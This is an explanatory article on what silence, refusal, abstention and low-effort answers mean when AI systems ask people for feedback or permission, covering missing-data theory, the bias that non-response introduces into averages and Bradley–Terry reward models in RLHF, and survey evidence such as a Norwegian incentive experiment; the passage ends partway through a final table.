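# How AI systems should interpret human refusal, abstention and silence when they ask for oversight

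## What can it mean when a person does not answer?

AI systems learn much of what people want and will permit by asking them. A chatbot invites its user to rate a reply. A company that trains a model pays raters to say which of two replies is better. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, asks for a missing detail or for permission to run a command. Each of these is an oversight request, meaning a question that an AI system puts to a person to learn what that person wants or allows. Many such requests get no usable answer, and somebody then has to decide what that means. A wrong decision can distort what the system learns about people's values, or lead an agent to act or stop when it should not have. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

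A coding assistant shows a programmer two drafts of an explanation and asks which she prefers. An hour later, it asks her to approve a command that would delete a folder of old test files. She answers neither question, and the log shows the same thing for both, a time stamp and an empty field. She may have been at lunch. She may have read the drafts and had no preference. She may think the deletion is a terrible idea and assume the assistant won't run the command without her approval.

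### Six cases

The simplest explanation is that the person never saw the request. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Standard Definitions* (2023), a code book for the outcomes of attempted interviews, points out that an email can reach a mailbox and still go unseen because of a spam filter or a full inbox. Such silence is at most evidence about the channel, not about the person's values or the quality of the question. A person may also have the request on screen without realizing that she can respond. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users for *Feedback by Design*, and four of the five who had little experience of using chatbots for complex work had not known that they could give feedback at all.

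Or she saw it and put it off. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day; the other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both stop and wait. In their mathematical model of this situation the person is free in any given period only with some probability, and answers at most one question per period. If she is free one period in five and four questions are waiting, the last of them gets its answer after twenty periods on average, however easy it is. The delay is evidence about her workload. It may also be weak evidence about how urgent she finds the question, since a sensible person deals first with whatever is costliest to leave. It is no evidence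 about what the answer will be. (The model has no place for people who never mean to reply: a question stays open until she answers it or the agent finds the information elsewhere.)

Survey practice treats postponement more strictly. AAPOR recommends that researchers code a missed appointment as a refusal unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. That makes sense for a survey with a closing date, but much less for an AI agent, because the person may be handling other requests first.

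She may also have seen the request and ignored it, with no intention of coming back. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), people answer surveys when they conclude that the rewards outweigh the drawbacks. On this view, ignoring a request mainly shows that answering did not seem worthwhile, and she could still have any opinion of the reply. Some of the users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed accepted a poor reply and fixed it themselves because that was faster, and others knew that something was wrong but could not put it into words. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, raises the possibility that users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button mostly when an exchange was notably good or bad. If so, the absence of a rating would suggest a middling exchange. The interviews give reason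 to doubt that this is generally true, because people who gave up in frustration also left no rating.

All the cases so far are of non-response, where the person gave no answer. A refusal is different because the person says that she will not answer, so she has noticed the request and made a choice about it. She may be objecting to being asked more than to the subject, perhaps because she finds the question intrusive or thinks that the agent should work it out for itself. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot, MICoBot, that uses refusals as evidence about a person's willingness to help. In one session the robot explained that it could not use scissors; the person then accepted its next two requests, and its estimate of that person's helpfulness rose to 0.8. A robot that overestimates willingness relies on the person too much, while one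 that underestimates it attempts steps at which it usually fails.

When an AI system asks for permission, a single button marked "No" can record either an answer or a refusal to answer. If the programmer replies "no, keep the folder", she has answered the question, but if she replies "stop asking me this", she has refused to answer it.

She might instead reply "I don't know" or "I can't compare these". This is an abstention, an explicit choice not to give a judgment. It is mainly evidence about the question, which may be ambiguous or require knowledge she lacks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a user who asks who the South African president is. One model names Jacob Zuma and another names Cyril Ramaphosa, and a rater who does not follow South African politics has no basis for choosing. Her abstention would differ from a tie, which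 is a judgment that neither reply is better, but common rating forms do not let her make that distinction. The five-point scale that Lambert reproduces in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has "Tie" in the middle, an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic has no midpoint, and neither has an option for "I can't tell". A rater who can't tell has to claim a tie, pick a side or leave without answering, so which of the six cases her uncertainty looks like depends on the form.

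In the last case, the programmer clicks the left-hand draft because it is on the left, and the log records an ordinary answer. This is a low-effort answer, a reply given without the evaluation that the question asked for. Software can make such answers very easy to give. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which outside tools can put questions to the user of an AI application, recommends that applications fill in a form's default values in advance. Someone who presses "Submit" without reading then returns a complete and valid answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give responses with no opinion behind them, and that this is common on the value questions that matter most for AI. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.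 Answers that look normal individually can therefore change many verdicts. The new verdicts are not necessarily right, because a rater can be inconsistent through honest difficulty as well as through haste.

How much of this a log records depends on the software. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the part of the standard that covers questions to users, has three outcomes: accept, decline and cancel. "Decline" covers an explicit rejection. "Cancel" covers a user who closed the window or pressed Escape, but also a browser that failed to load the page, so a request that nobody saw gets the same code as one that somebody saw and dismissed. The Agent Client Protocol, a similar standard, has the same three outcomes and requires agents to treat any action they do not recognise as a cancellation. Survey researchers keep much more detailed records. AAPOR has separate codes for a person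 who logged on and completed nothing, one who returned a blank questionnaire, one who was too ill and one who did not speak the language. It also warns against confusing what happened at the last attempt with what to do next, such as "call back", and an agent's log entry that reads "retry scheduled" is the same mistake.

### Noticing and answering

A reply requires two things, that the person notices the request and that she then answers it:

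P(reply) = P(notice) × P(answer, once noticed)

A person's response propensity, the probability that she answers a given request, is the probability of reaching her multiplied by the probability that she cooperates once reached. Survey researchers measure the two separately, as a contact rate (the share of cases in which they reached someone) and a cooperation rate (the share of eligible contacted cases that gave an interview).

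A person has to notice a request before they can answer it, and a log of unanswered requests does not show which step failed. Suppose that one user notices half of all requests and answers 80% of those, while another notices 80% and answers half of those. Both answer 40% of all requests. Out of 100 requests, each leaves 60 unanswered, but the first user never saw 50 of her 60, while the second saw 40 of his and did not reply. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of the 40%, but it still does not show how often each user notices requests or how often they answer the ones they notice.

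Real figures are just as hard to split between the two factors. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 turns of Google developers' conversations with an internal coding assistant and found that the developers had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on 0.6% of them. The researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work, which places the whole shortfall in the second factor. That is plausible for professionals who used the tool regularly. But the rate would also be 0.6% if developers noticed the buttons on 10% of turns and clicked on 6% of those, and the novices whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed were plainly held back by the first factor.

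Silence is weaker evidence of a person's opinion when fewer people notice the request. Suppose that, among people who notice it, 80% of those who object to a proposed action speak up, as do 20% of those who are content. If nine in ten people notice, a contented person is about 2.9 times as likely to stay silent as an objector, so silence is decent evidence of contentment. If only one in ten notices, the ratio falls to about 1.07 and silence is almost no evidence of contentment, even though nobody's attitude has changed.

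Separating the factors takes information from outside the log, such as a read receipt, or a design that controls when the request appears. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, sent 26,750 short questionnaires to the phones of 592 people in Germany, with each notification appearing only while the person was actively using the phone. This should have made most prompts hard to miss, but participants still left more than a fifth unanswered. The best predictor of whether someone would answer was that person's own record of answering. Physical surroundings came next, with more answers from people at home and fewer from people on trains, and personality added very little. Given one answered and one missed prompt, the best statistical model picked out the answered one 72% of the time, or 59% of the time without the record of past behaviour. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.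 Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021), in *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, had 228 students wear audio recorders to learn what they were doing when they missed a prompt.

Whether a person can be reached and whether they cooperate are not fully independent. The National Research Council observes that more and more people limit how easily others can reach them, and questions whether the distinction between contact and cooperation is still useful. For example, a programmer who mutes her AI assistant's notifications will not notice its next request, but she chose to mute them.

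### From comparisons to rewards

Non-answers matter for training because of how developers turn people's judgments into a model's behaviour. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers written by people. They then show raters pairs of replies to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to predict a reply's quality as a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

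The link between a rater's choice and the reward is usually the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the log-odds that a rater prefers A equal the difference between them:

log [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = r(A) − r(B)

If the two rewards are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A gets about 73% of choices, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

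Every record in this scheme has a winner and a loser. The formula has no term for a rater who said nothing, so whoever prepares the data has to decide beforehand how to treat that silence.

### Four simple treatments

Suppose an assistant asks for a thumbs-up (+1) or a thumbs-down (−1) on 100 similar replies, and gets 30 up, 10 down and 60 silences. The average score depends largely on how the developer treats the silences.

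| Treatment of silence | Average score | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | +0.50 | Silent users would have voted as the others did |
| Score it zero | +0.20 | Silence marks an opinion midway between up and down |
| Count it as approval | +0.80 | Everyone who disliked the reply clicked |
| Count it as disapproval | −0.40 | Everyone who liked the reply clicked |

The table's condition for approval looks weak in the Google data. About 7% of all turns drew a follow-up message that an automatic classifier labeled negative, while only 0.6% drew a click on either button, so developers made most of their complaints in their next message rather than with the buttons. Counting silence as disapproval has the opposite problem, because it penalizes whatever the assistant happened to show to busy people. This is an objection to using silence as a training label, but an agent can still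 leave the folder alone until the programmer says yes, without believing that she disapproves.

Scoring silence as zero in a comparison counts it as a tie, with half a vote for each side, because only differences between rewards matter and a zero can only mean "no difference". If 30 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 say nothing, the recorded choices alone give a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10. Counting the silences as ties changes the split to 60 to 40 and reduces the difference to about 0.41. The system would infer that people care much less about the choice than those who answered did, even though the other 60 may never have seen the question.

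Dropping unanswered requests is the default when nobody decides how to treat them. In the kind of training that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls offline RLHF, developers work from a file of comparisons collected in advance, and unanswered requests don't appear in that file. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which tests its method on simulated users, adopts this treatment openly and models skipped feedback as labels that go missing by chance. The only harm from dropping is lost precision if silence is unrelated to what the person would have said and to anything else relevant, a condition that statisticians call missing completely at random. Silence caused by an app crash might meet this condition, but it isn't met when a programmer skips the rating because the reply was so bad that she closed the window.

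## When do missing answers bias what a system learns?

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing, and statisticians still classify these processes using terms that grew out of his answer. Let x be everything the system has recorded about a request, such as the prompt, the reply and the time of day, and let y be the answer the person would give if she gave one. Her response propensity, π(x, y), can depend on both.

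Answers are missing completely at random when π is the same for every request. A developer gets close to this by asking users to rate one reply in twenty, chosen at random, provided that every user who is asked gives a rating.

Answers are missing at random when π varies with x but, for a given x, not with y. For example, this happens when programmers rate fewer replies late at night, the log includes the time, and at any given hour a programmer who liked the reply is as likely to rate it as one who didn't. Despite the name, the gaps in such a log can be very uneven. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) describes a way to create this condition on purpose. Researchers use only features they already have for every AI output to choose which outputs people should label. This controls which questions people get, but not who answers them.

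Answers are missing not at random when the probability that a person answers (π) varies with the answer they would give (y), even among cases with the same observed features (x). This happens, for example, when people click a feedback button mostly because a reply annoyed them.

Whether ratings are missing at random depends on what the log records as well as on how people behave. Programmers working late at night may be harder to please as well as less likely to answer. If the log has no time stamps, its silences come disproportionately from people who would have given bad ratings, and data that would otherwise be missing at random are missing not at random, even though people's behavior is the same.

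Research on recommender systems gives good reason to expect that ratings are not missing at random. In a survey for *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), 64.85% of users said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Most users rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about, and somewhat more often than songs they hated. Vernade and Cappé (2015), in *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, found a similar pattern in film ratings, where higher ratings went with a higher propensity to pick the film. Favourites are overrepresented in both cases, but feedback on a work tool could easily overrepresent complaints, so a developer can't assume the direction of the bias.

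### The bias of an average

Suppose that a developer averages the ratings that arrived. In a large log, this average is close to E[πy] / E[π], because each person's answer counts in proportion to her chance of giving it. The definition of covariance says that E[πy] = E[π] E[y] + Cov(π, y). Dividing by E[π] and subtracting the true average E[y] leaves the bias:

average of those who answered − average of everyone = Cov(π, y) / E[π]

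The formula goes back to Bethlehem (1988). Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, point out that a low response rate does not by itself cause bias, because the bias is zero whenever people's propensity to respond does not covary with their answers. However, the largest possible bias grows as fewer people answer.

Suppose 70% of 10,000 replies are good, and satisfied users rate 1% of the time while dissatisfied users rate 4%. The 7,000 good replies get 70 thumbs-up and the 3,000 bad ones get 120 thumbs-down, so the developer sees 190 ratings, of which only 36.8% are positive. The formula gives the same result. The mean propensity is 0.019 and the covariance is 0.007 − 0.019 × 0.7 = −0.0063. Dividing the covariance by the mean propensity gives a bias of −33.2 percentage points.

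The bias depends on the ratio of the rates at which the two groups respond, rather than the difference between them. If satisfied users rated 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 40%, ten times as many ratings would arrive as in the original example, but still only 36.8% would be positive. If the rates were 61% and 64%, the gap would be three points, as in the original example, but 69% of ratings would be positive. Feedback buttons that few people use are therefore vulnerable to differences in motivation that would hardly matter in a survey that most people answer.

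Passive signals, such as whether a user copies a reply, have a similar problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users copy a reply only if they both like it and are inclined to act on it. Users may copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they enjoyed it. Suppose that 60% of users like a factual answer and 50% of those copy it, while 90% like a conversational reply and 5% of those copy it. The copy rates are then 30% and 4.5%. A system that treats a missing copy as dislike would rank the factual answer higher, even though more users like the conversational reply.

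A developer might hope that the bias cancels when she compares two versions of an assistant, since both suffer from it. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2025), in *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, show that a difference between two groups is right only if the groups' biases are equal. In their survey of University of Wisconsin–Madison undergraduates, with a response rate of 16%, men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to say that they intended to become entrepreneurs. The researchers' corrected estimate of the gap is 15 points. Men who answered were keener on entrepreneurship than men in general, and women who answered were less keen than women in general, so the two errors added up. (The correction extrapolates from late responders to people who never responded, so the 15 points depend on a model too.)

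The bias in ratings can differ between two versions of an assistant even when users treat both alike. Suppose the new version gives good replies 80% of the time instead of 70%, and satisfied users still rate 1% of replies while dissatisfied users rate 4%. Then 50% of the new version's ratings are positive, compared with 36.8% of the old one's, so an improvement of 10 percentage points looks like one of 13. In log-odds, however, the true improvement and the measured one are both 0.54. Dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate as satisfied ones in both versions, which lowers each version's log-odds by log 4 and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

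### The shift in a comparison

Bradley–Terry rewards are on the log-odds scale, which makes the effect of non-response on them easy to calculate. Let p be the share of people who prefer reply A to reply B. Those who prefer A answer with probability a, and those who prefer B answer with probability b. Recorded votes for A are then proportional to p × a and votes for B to (1 − p) × b, so

observed log-odds = log [ p / (1 − p) ] + log (a / b)

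The first term is the true reward gap, and the second is an error that depends only on how willing each reply's supporters are to answer. If 60% of people prefer A, the true gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or +0.405. Suppose A's supporters answer 30% of the time and B's 60%. Out of 100 people, 18 vote for A and 24 for B, which gives A 42.9% of the votes. The error is log(0.3 / 0.6), or −0.693, so the learned gap is −0.288. This has the wrong sign, and training on these rewards would favor the reply that most people like less.

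This assumes that training reproduces whatever shares are in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) establishes when it does. The paper splits the Bradley–Terry training objective into a constant and a weighted sum with one term for each pair of replies. Each term measures the mismatch between the share of recorded comparisons that reply A won and the share that the model predicts, and its weight is how often the pair appears in the data. If some set of rewards matches every recorded share, then with enough data training finds those rewards. The paper is not about non-response, but its result implies that a perfectly trained reward model in the example predicts the recorded share, 42.9%.

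The sign flips when B's supporters are more than p / (1 − p) times as likely to answer as A's, where p is the share of people who prefer A. That threshold is 1.5 for a 60–40 split and nine for a 90–10 split, and a ninefold difference seems unlikely for most questions. Selection bias is therefore most likely to reverse a verdict when people are closely divided.

A reversed verdict need not look odd in the data. Suppose that a person's chance of answering depends only on which reply she prefers, and write g(A) for the propensity of those who prefer A. The formula becomes

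observed log-odds = [ r(A) + log g(A) ] − [ r(B) + log g(B) ]

This is another Bradley–Terry model, with log g added to every reward. If people who prefer a blunt reply answer twice as often as people who prefer a polite one, the reward for every blunt reply rises by 0.69 relative to every polite one. The model still fits perfectly, so a developer can't detect this bias by checking the fit.

### When dropping the silences does no harm

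According to *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022), dropping incomplete records is generally justified only when data are missing completely at random. That is right for an overall average, but a reward model has a narrower job, which is to predict the answer for a given prompt and given replies. If the propensity depends only on x, then

P(y | x, answered) = π(x) P(y | x) / π(x) = P(y | x)

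Among requests with the same x, the ones people answered are a fair sample of all of them. Dropping the unanswered requests reduces precision but causes no bias, as long as the model accounts for everything in x that affects both the chance that people answer and what they answer.

For example, suppose that 80% of people prefer the longer of two replies when they ask a research question, and 20% do when they ask a quick factual one. The assistant gets equal numbers of both. Users answer 30% of comparisons about research questions and 10% of those about quick ones, regardless of which reply they prefer. A reward model that takes the type of question as an input learns a reward gap of +1.39 for length on research questions and −1.39 on quick ones, and both are correct. A model without that input would learn a gap of zero if everyone answered. In the answers users actually give, the longer reply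 wins 65% of the time, so this model learns a gap of +0.62 for length on every question.

The same thing happens if the type of question is among the inputs but the model is too rigid to use it, for instance because it allows only one bonus for length. No set of rewards then matches all the recorded shares. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that training produces the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear often. Non-response changes how often each pair appears, so it changes the fit even if nobody's silence depended on their opinion. The model therefore also has to be well specified, meaning that its form can represent the true preferences.

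Real reward models may not meet these conditions. In the basic setup, they take in the prompt and the reply but nothing about the person. Interviews in *Feedback by Design* showed that some inexperienced users don't know they can give feedback. If novices want longer explanations than experts do, their silence shifts the learned rewards, and a model with no input for experience level can't correct for it. There must also be some answers for every kind of request. A model trained without any ratings of legal answers has to extrapolate from other subjects.

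Under Rubin's theory, an analyst can ignore the missing-data process only if the parameters that govern it are also separate from those that govern the answers. When they are not, ignoring the process wastes information more than it causes bias. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) studies such a case. Whether an annotator labels an item depends only on its features, but the chance of getting a label is tied to the classifier itself, for example because annotators tend to skip items near the boundary between two classes. A skipped item then provides information about where the boundary lies, which is lost if the item is dropped. In the paper's simulations, using this information produced small gains.

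### Why more ratings do not help

With 190 ratings, of which 36.8% are positive, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 44%. With 19,000 ratings from the same users, it runs from about 36% to 37.5%. The true figure is 70% in both cases, so the extra ratings only narrow the interval around the wrong value. *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) makes the general point that even unlimited sampling would recover only the distribution of the observed data.

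Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the error. Let N be the size of the population, f the fraction of it that answered, σ the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include it. Then

error = ρ × √[ (1 − f) / f ] × σ

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is the covariance formula with who actually answered in place of each person's propensity to answer, and it assumes nothing about how people decide to answer. It does require that the recorded answers are true, so it doesn't cover low-effort answers. In the thumbs example, f is 0.019, σ is 0.458 and ρ is −0.10. That correlation, which many researchers would call weak, makes 70% approval appear as 37%.

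The identity also gives an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose average would have the same mean squared error. It is roughly

effective sample size ≈ [ f / (1 − f) ] × (1 / ρ²)

For the 190 ratings, this comes to about two, so they give roughly as much information on the overall share of good replies as asking two users at random and getting an answer from both.

Meng's best-known case is the 2016 US presidential election. By his own "very rough 'guesstimate'", pooling all the pre-election polls would give the opinions of up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To find a realistic ρ, he compared each state's figures in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, with the actual vote. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With f at 0.01, the effective sample size is (0.01 /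 0.99) × 39,600 = 400. The pool's apparent margin of error is 0.06 percentage points, but the margin for 400 random answers is about 5 percentage points.

The figures are right, but −0.005 makes the bias sound smaller than it is. Meng notes that it corresponds to a response rate 0.1 percentage points lower among Trump's supporters, when the overall rate is 1%. They are therefore about a tenth less likely to answer, which is enough to make a tied race look as if Trump is losing 47.5% to 52.5%. A bias of that size matters in a close election, so the result doesn't show that a negligible bias can ruin a huge dataset.

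Meng's identity implies that, for a fixed ρ, the error measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population size. The state results for Trump's vote agree with this, as the survey's estimates fell further outside their confidence intervals in states with more voters. There was no such trend for Hillary Clinton's vote. The same people answered the same survey, so the quality of a dataset depends on the question it is used to answer. Feedback may likewise be reliable on whether code runs but badly skewed on whether the assistant was condescending.

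Getting answers from a larger fraction of the population does help. Meng compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records that cover 80% of the population, and finds that the records are more accurate unless their ρ is about 26 times the survey's. But when a chatbot gains users, the fraction of replies they rate usually stays the same. Suppose users rate 0.6% of 100 million replies, the rate that Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers, and ρ is again −0.005. The 600,000 ratings then have an effective sample size of about 240. If 70% of the replies are good, about 67% of the ratings are positive. An error of three points may be tolerable for tracking general satisfaction, but the textbook confidence interval calculated by the chatbot's developer would extend only about a tenth of a point either way.

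Non-response can also affect which questions a system asks next. In active learning, a system requests the labels that look most useful given what it has learned so far. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (2023) distinguishes two effects of missing labels, a smaller training set and a less balanced one. Both carry over into later rounds because the current model selects the next requests. Active learning also creates imbalance by itself, which non-response can partly cancel. Without knowing who is silent and why, a developer can't tell whether non-response is adding to that imbalance or reducing it.

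### Why the ratings cannot identify the mechanism

The log from the thumbs example contains 70 thumbs-up, 120 thumbs-down and 9,810 silences. Each row of this table would produce that log, apart from rounding.

| Share of good replies | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1.3% |
| 36.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 1% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 12% |

The log gives only two independent numbers for three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit. Silence is unrelated to satisfaction only in the second row. Without further assumptions, the log shows only that the share of good replies is between 0.7%, if everyone who was silent was dissatisfied, and 98.8%, if everyone who was silent was satisfied.

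Even with a richer dataset, fit alone cannot show whether answers are missing at random. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any model in which data are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data exactly as well. The proof splits the fitted model into a part about the observed answers, which it keeps, and a part about the missing ones. It replaces the second part with the predictions that would hold if, given the observed data, missing answers followed the same pattern as all the others. This does not change the fit, because there are no data to compare those predictions with, but it can completely change what the model predicts for the missing answers.

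Researchers publish tests of one mechanism against the other. Molenberghs and colleagues explain that such a test is valid if the assumed form of the model is right, for instance if satisfaction follows a bell curve and the propensity to answer rises smoothly with it. The observed data can't confirm that form for people who never answered. *Boosting prediction with data missing not at random* (2025) adds that results based on such assumptions are often sensitive to small errors in them.

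A developer can, however, use a log to show that answers are not missing completely at random. If users rate 2% of replies about code and 0.5% of replies about cooking, the probability of a rating varies with the subject. She can then add the subject to the model's inputs, but she still does not know whether disappointed users are more likely than others to rate replies about cooking.

Evidence on that has to come from outside the ratings. The researchers in the song study asked users how they decide what to rate. Meng could calculate ρ because an election produces an official count, but there is no such count of satisfied chatbot users. A developer can follow up with a random sample of users who gave no rating, but some of them will not answer that request either.

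## What do surveys show about people who do not respond?

Survey researchers can sometimes learn how nonrespondents would have answered, when a census or tax register records the same information about everyone. They can then measure how much respondents differ from nonrespondents and whether a higher response rate reduces the difference.

### Response rates and bias

Two large reviews seem to disagree. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, pooled 59 studies that measured the bias in particular estimates. As the National Research Council reports, they found very little correlation between that bias and the survey's nonresponse rate. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, pooled 69 papers and found that surveys with higher response rates were more representative.

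Cornesse and Bosnjak used two measures. One compares the make-up of a sample, such as its share of women, with official figures and takes the median gap, which averaged 4.4 percentage points across surveys. The other, called the R-indicator, uses facts known about everyone invited to estimate each person's response propensity:

R = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the propensities)

The R-indicator is 1 if everyone is equally likely to answer and 0 if half the people are certain to answer and the other half certain not to. The average was 0.84. A response rate 10 points higher was associated with an R-indicator about 0.014 higher and a median gap about 0.2 percentage points smaller. The paper reports both associations as significant, but the second is 1.8 times its standard error, which would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Response rates explained about 8% of the variation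 in the R-indicator and 2% of the variation in the median gap.

With effects this small, the two reviews agree more closely than their summaries suggest. The bias in an average also equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap between the average answers of those who did and those who did not. A survey that misses 60% of people, with a gap of 2 points, is off by 1.2 points, while one that misses 20%, with a gap of 15 points, is off by 3. If the gap varies widely between questions, response rates can be related to bias on average and still be nearly useless for judging a particular result.

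The reviews also measured different things. Official figures exist mostly for traits such as age and sex, and a sample can match the population on those traits but still misrepresent its opinions. Cornesse and Bosnjak's data also include volunteer panels, whose median gap was about 2 points larger than that of random samples. They warn that their analysis does not support causal claims. A survey agency that can afford to pursue reluctant people may also do other things well.

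The R-indicator can also be misleadingly high when almost nobody responds, which matters for AI feedback. Propensities that are all close to zero cannot differ by much in absolute terms, however large the ratio between them. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose satisfied users rate 1% of replies and whose dissatisfied users rate 4%, the propensities have a standard deviation of about 0.014. Even a developer who knew which users were satisfied would get an R-indicator of 0.97, better than the average survey, although the share of positive ratings was 33 points too low.

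Jabkowski and colleagues examined whether bias grew as response rates fell, using 776 random-sample surveys from four European projects between 1999 and 2020. Their check for bias needs no outside data. Among heterosexual couples who live in two-person households, exactly half the people are women, so a sample that differs from half by more than chance would explain shows signs of bias. Response rates fell by 7 or 8 percentage points per decade, but this bias did not grow. Still, in each project, between 20% and 25% of the surveys missed 50% by more than the usual margin of error, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

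This is reassuring about sex ratios in well-run surveys where about half the people answer. The researchers say it may not hold at very low response rates, and a result about sex may not apply to whether people were pleased or annoyed with a reply.

Some traits are closely tied to whether people answer surveys. The National Research Council describes research in the United States which found that volunteers answer surveys more often than other people. As response rates declined, surveys probably overrepresented volunteers more and more, which could hide a real fall in volunteering. Volunteers also answer more often within demographic groups, so giving more weight to groups that rarely answer does not remove the bias. On other subjects, working harder to get responses changes the results little. The Pew Research Center compared its usual five-day survey, which had a response rate of 25%, with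 a longer one that reached 50%, and found no statistically significant difference in 77 of 84 comparisons. The other seven differed by 4 to 8 points.

### A survey with the true answers on file

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) uses unusually good data on people who do not respond. In April 2020, shortly after Norway's lockdown began, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to take a survey about their work. The analysis covers the 92% assigned to answer online, of whom 47.4% completed the survey. Each person was randomly assigned a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The agency could also link everyone to official records of earnings and employment, whether or not they answered.

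The prize raised the response rate from 45.7% with no incentive to 51.6% with a 7% or 10% chance of the card, but the people who responded to it were less representative. Before the lockdown, participants without an incentive had earned 18% more per month than the population as a whole, and those with a high incentive had earned 30% more.

An error of this size could have misled the government. Employment fell by 7 percentage points after the lockdown began. But 58% of the high-incentive participants had jobs at that point, so anyone who compared that figure with the official rate before the lockdown, 57%, would have concluded that employment had hardly changed.

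The problem was that the people who answered were unrepresentative, rather than that they gave false answers. The researchers could check some replies against the records, and 98% of the answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched.

The standard remedy is to give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Dutz and colleagues first weighted by features of people's municipalities, which changed little. They then weighted by each person's age, gender, schooling and immigration status, which often made the estimates worse. In the high-incentive group, the unweighted estimate of the share of people who had lost their jobs was 2.1 percentage points too high, and the weighted estimate was 4.6 points too high. Machine-learning methods and other ways of filling in missing answers also left substantial bias.

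Weighting fails when the respondents within a group are unlike the rest of that group. Suppose few young immigrants answer, and most who do have just lost their jobs and want to talk about it. Counting each of them two or three times gives the survey the right number of young immigrants, but it also counts each of their job losses two or three times.

The prizes were assigned at random, so we can estimate how many of the people who took part because of the money had applied for unemployment benefits. Out of every 1,000 people invited without an incentive, 457 took part, and about 34 of those had applied. Out of every 1,000 invited with a high incentive, 516 took part, and about 54 had applied. The 59 extra participants account for the 20 extra applicants, so about a third of them had applied, compared with 7.5% of those who took part without an incentive. This estimate assumes that the prize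 discouraged nobody from taking part, and it is rough, with a standard error of more than 11 percentage points. Dutz and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in age, gender, schooling or immigration status, so weighting by those traits could hardly have corrected for the difference in applications.

### Not seeing and not wanting

Dutz and colleagues next tried statistical models that allow for unrecorded differences between respondents and non-respondents, but several did badly. Many such models place everyone on a single scale from most to least willing to answer, then extend the trend seen among respondents to people further along it. High earners were harder to recruit without a prize, so these models predicted that people who never answered earned even more. According to the records, they had earned less. Participants had earned an average of $3,795 a month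 before the lockdown, compared with $3,096 in the population, which implies roughly $2,500 for non-participants.

The researchers' explanation is that people stay silent for two separate reasons. Active nonparticipants see the invitation and decide that it isn't worth their time, while passive nonparticipants never see it. These are the two factors in the product P(notice) × P(answer, once noticed), and the survey had a lever for each. The prize made people more willing to answer, and a reminder on April 27 gave them another chance to notice. The two levers brought in very different people:

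| When they took part | Share of people invited | Monthly earnings before lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reminder, with or without a prize | 38% | $3,746 |
| Before the reminder, but only for a prize | 5% | $6,766 |
| After the reminder, with or without a prize | 7% | $3,244 |
| After the reminder, but only for a prize | 1% | Too few to tell |
| Never | 48% | Not observed in the survey |

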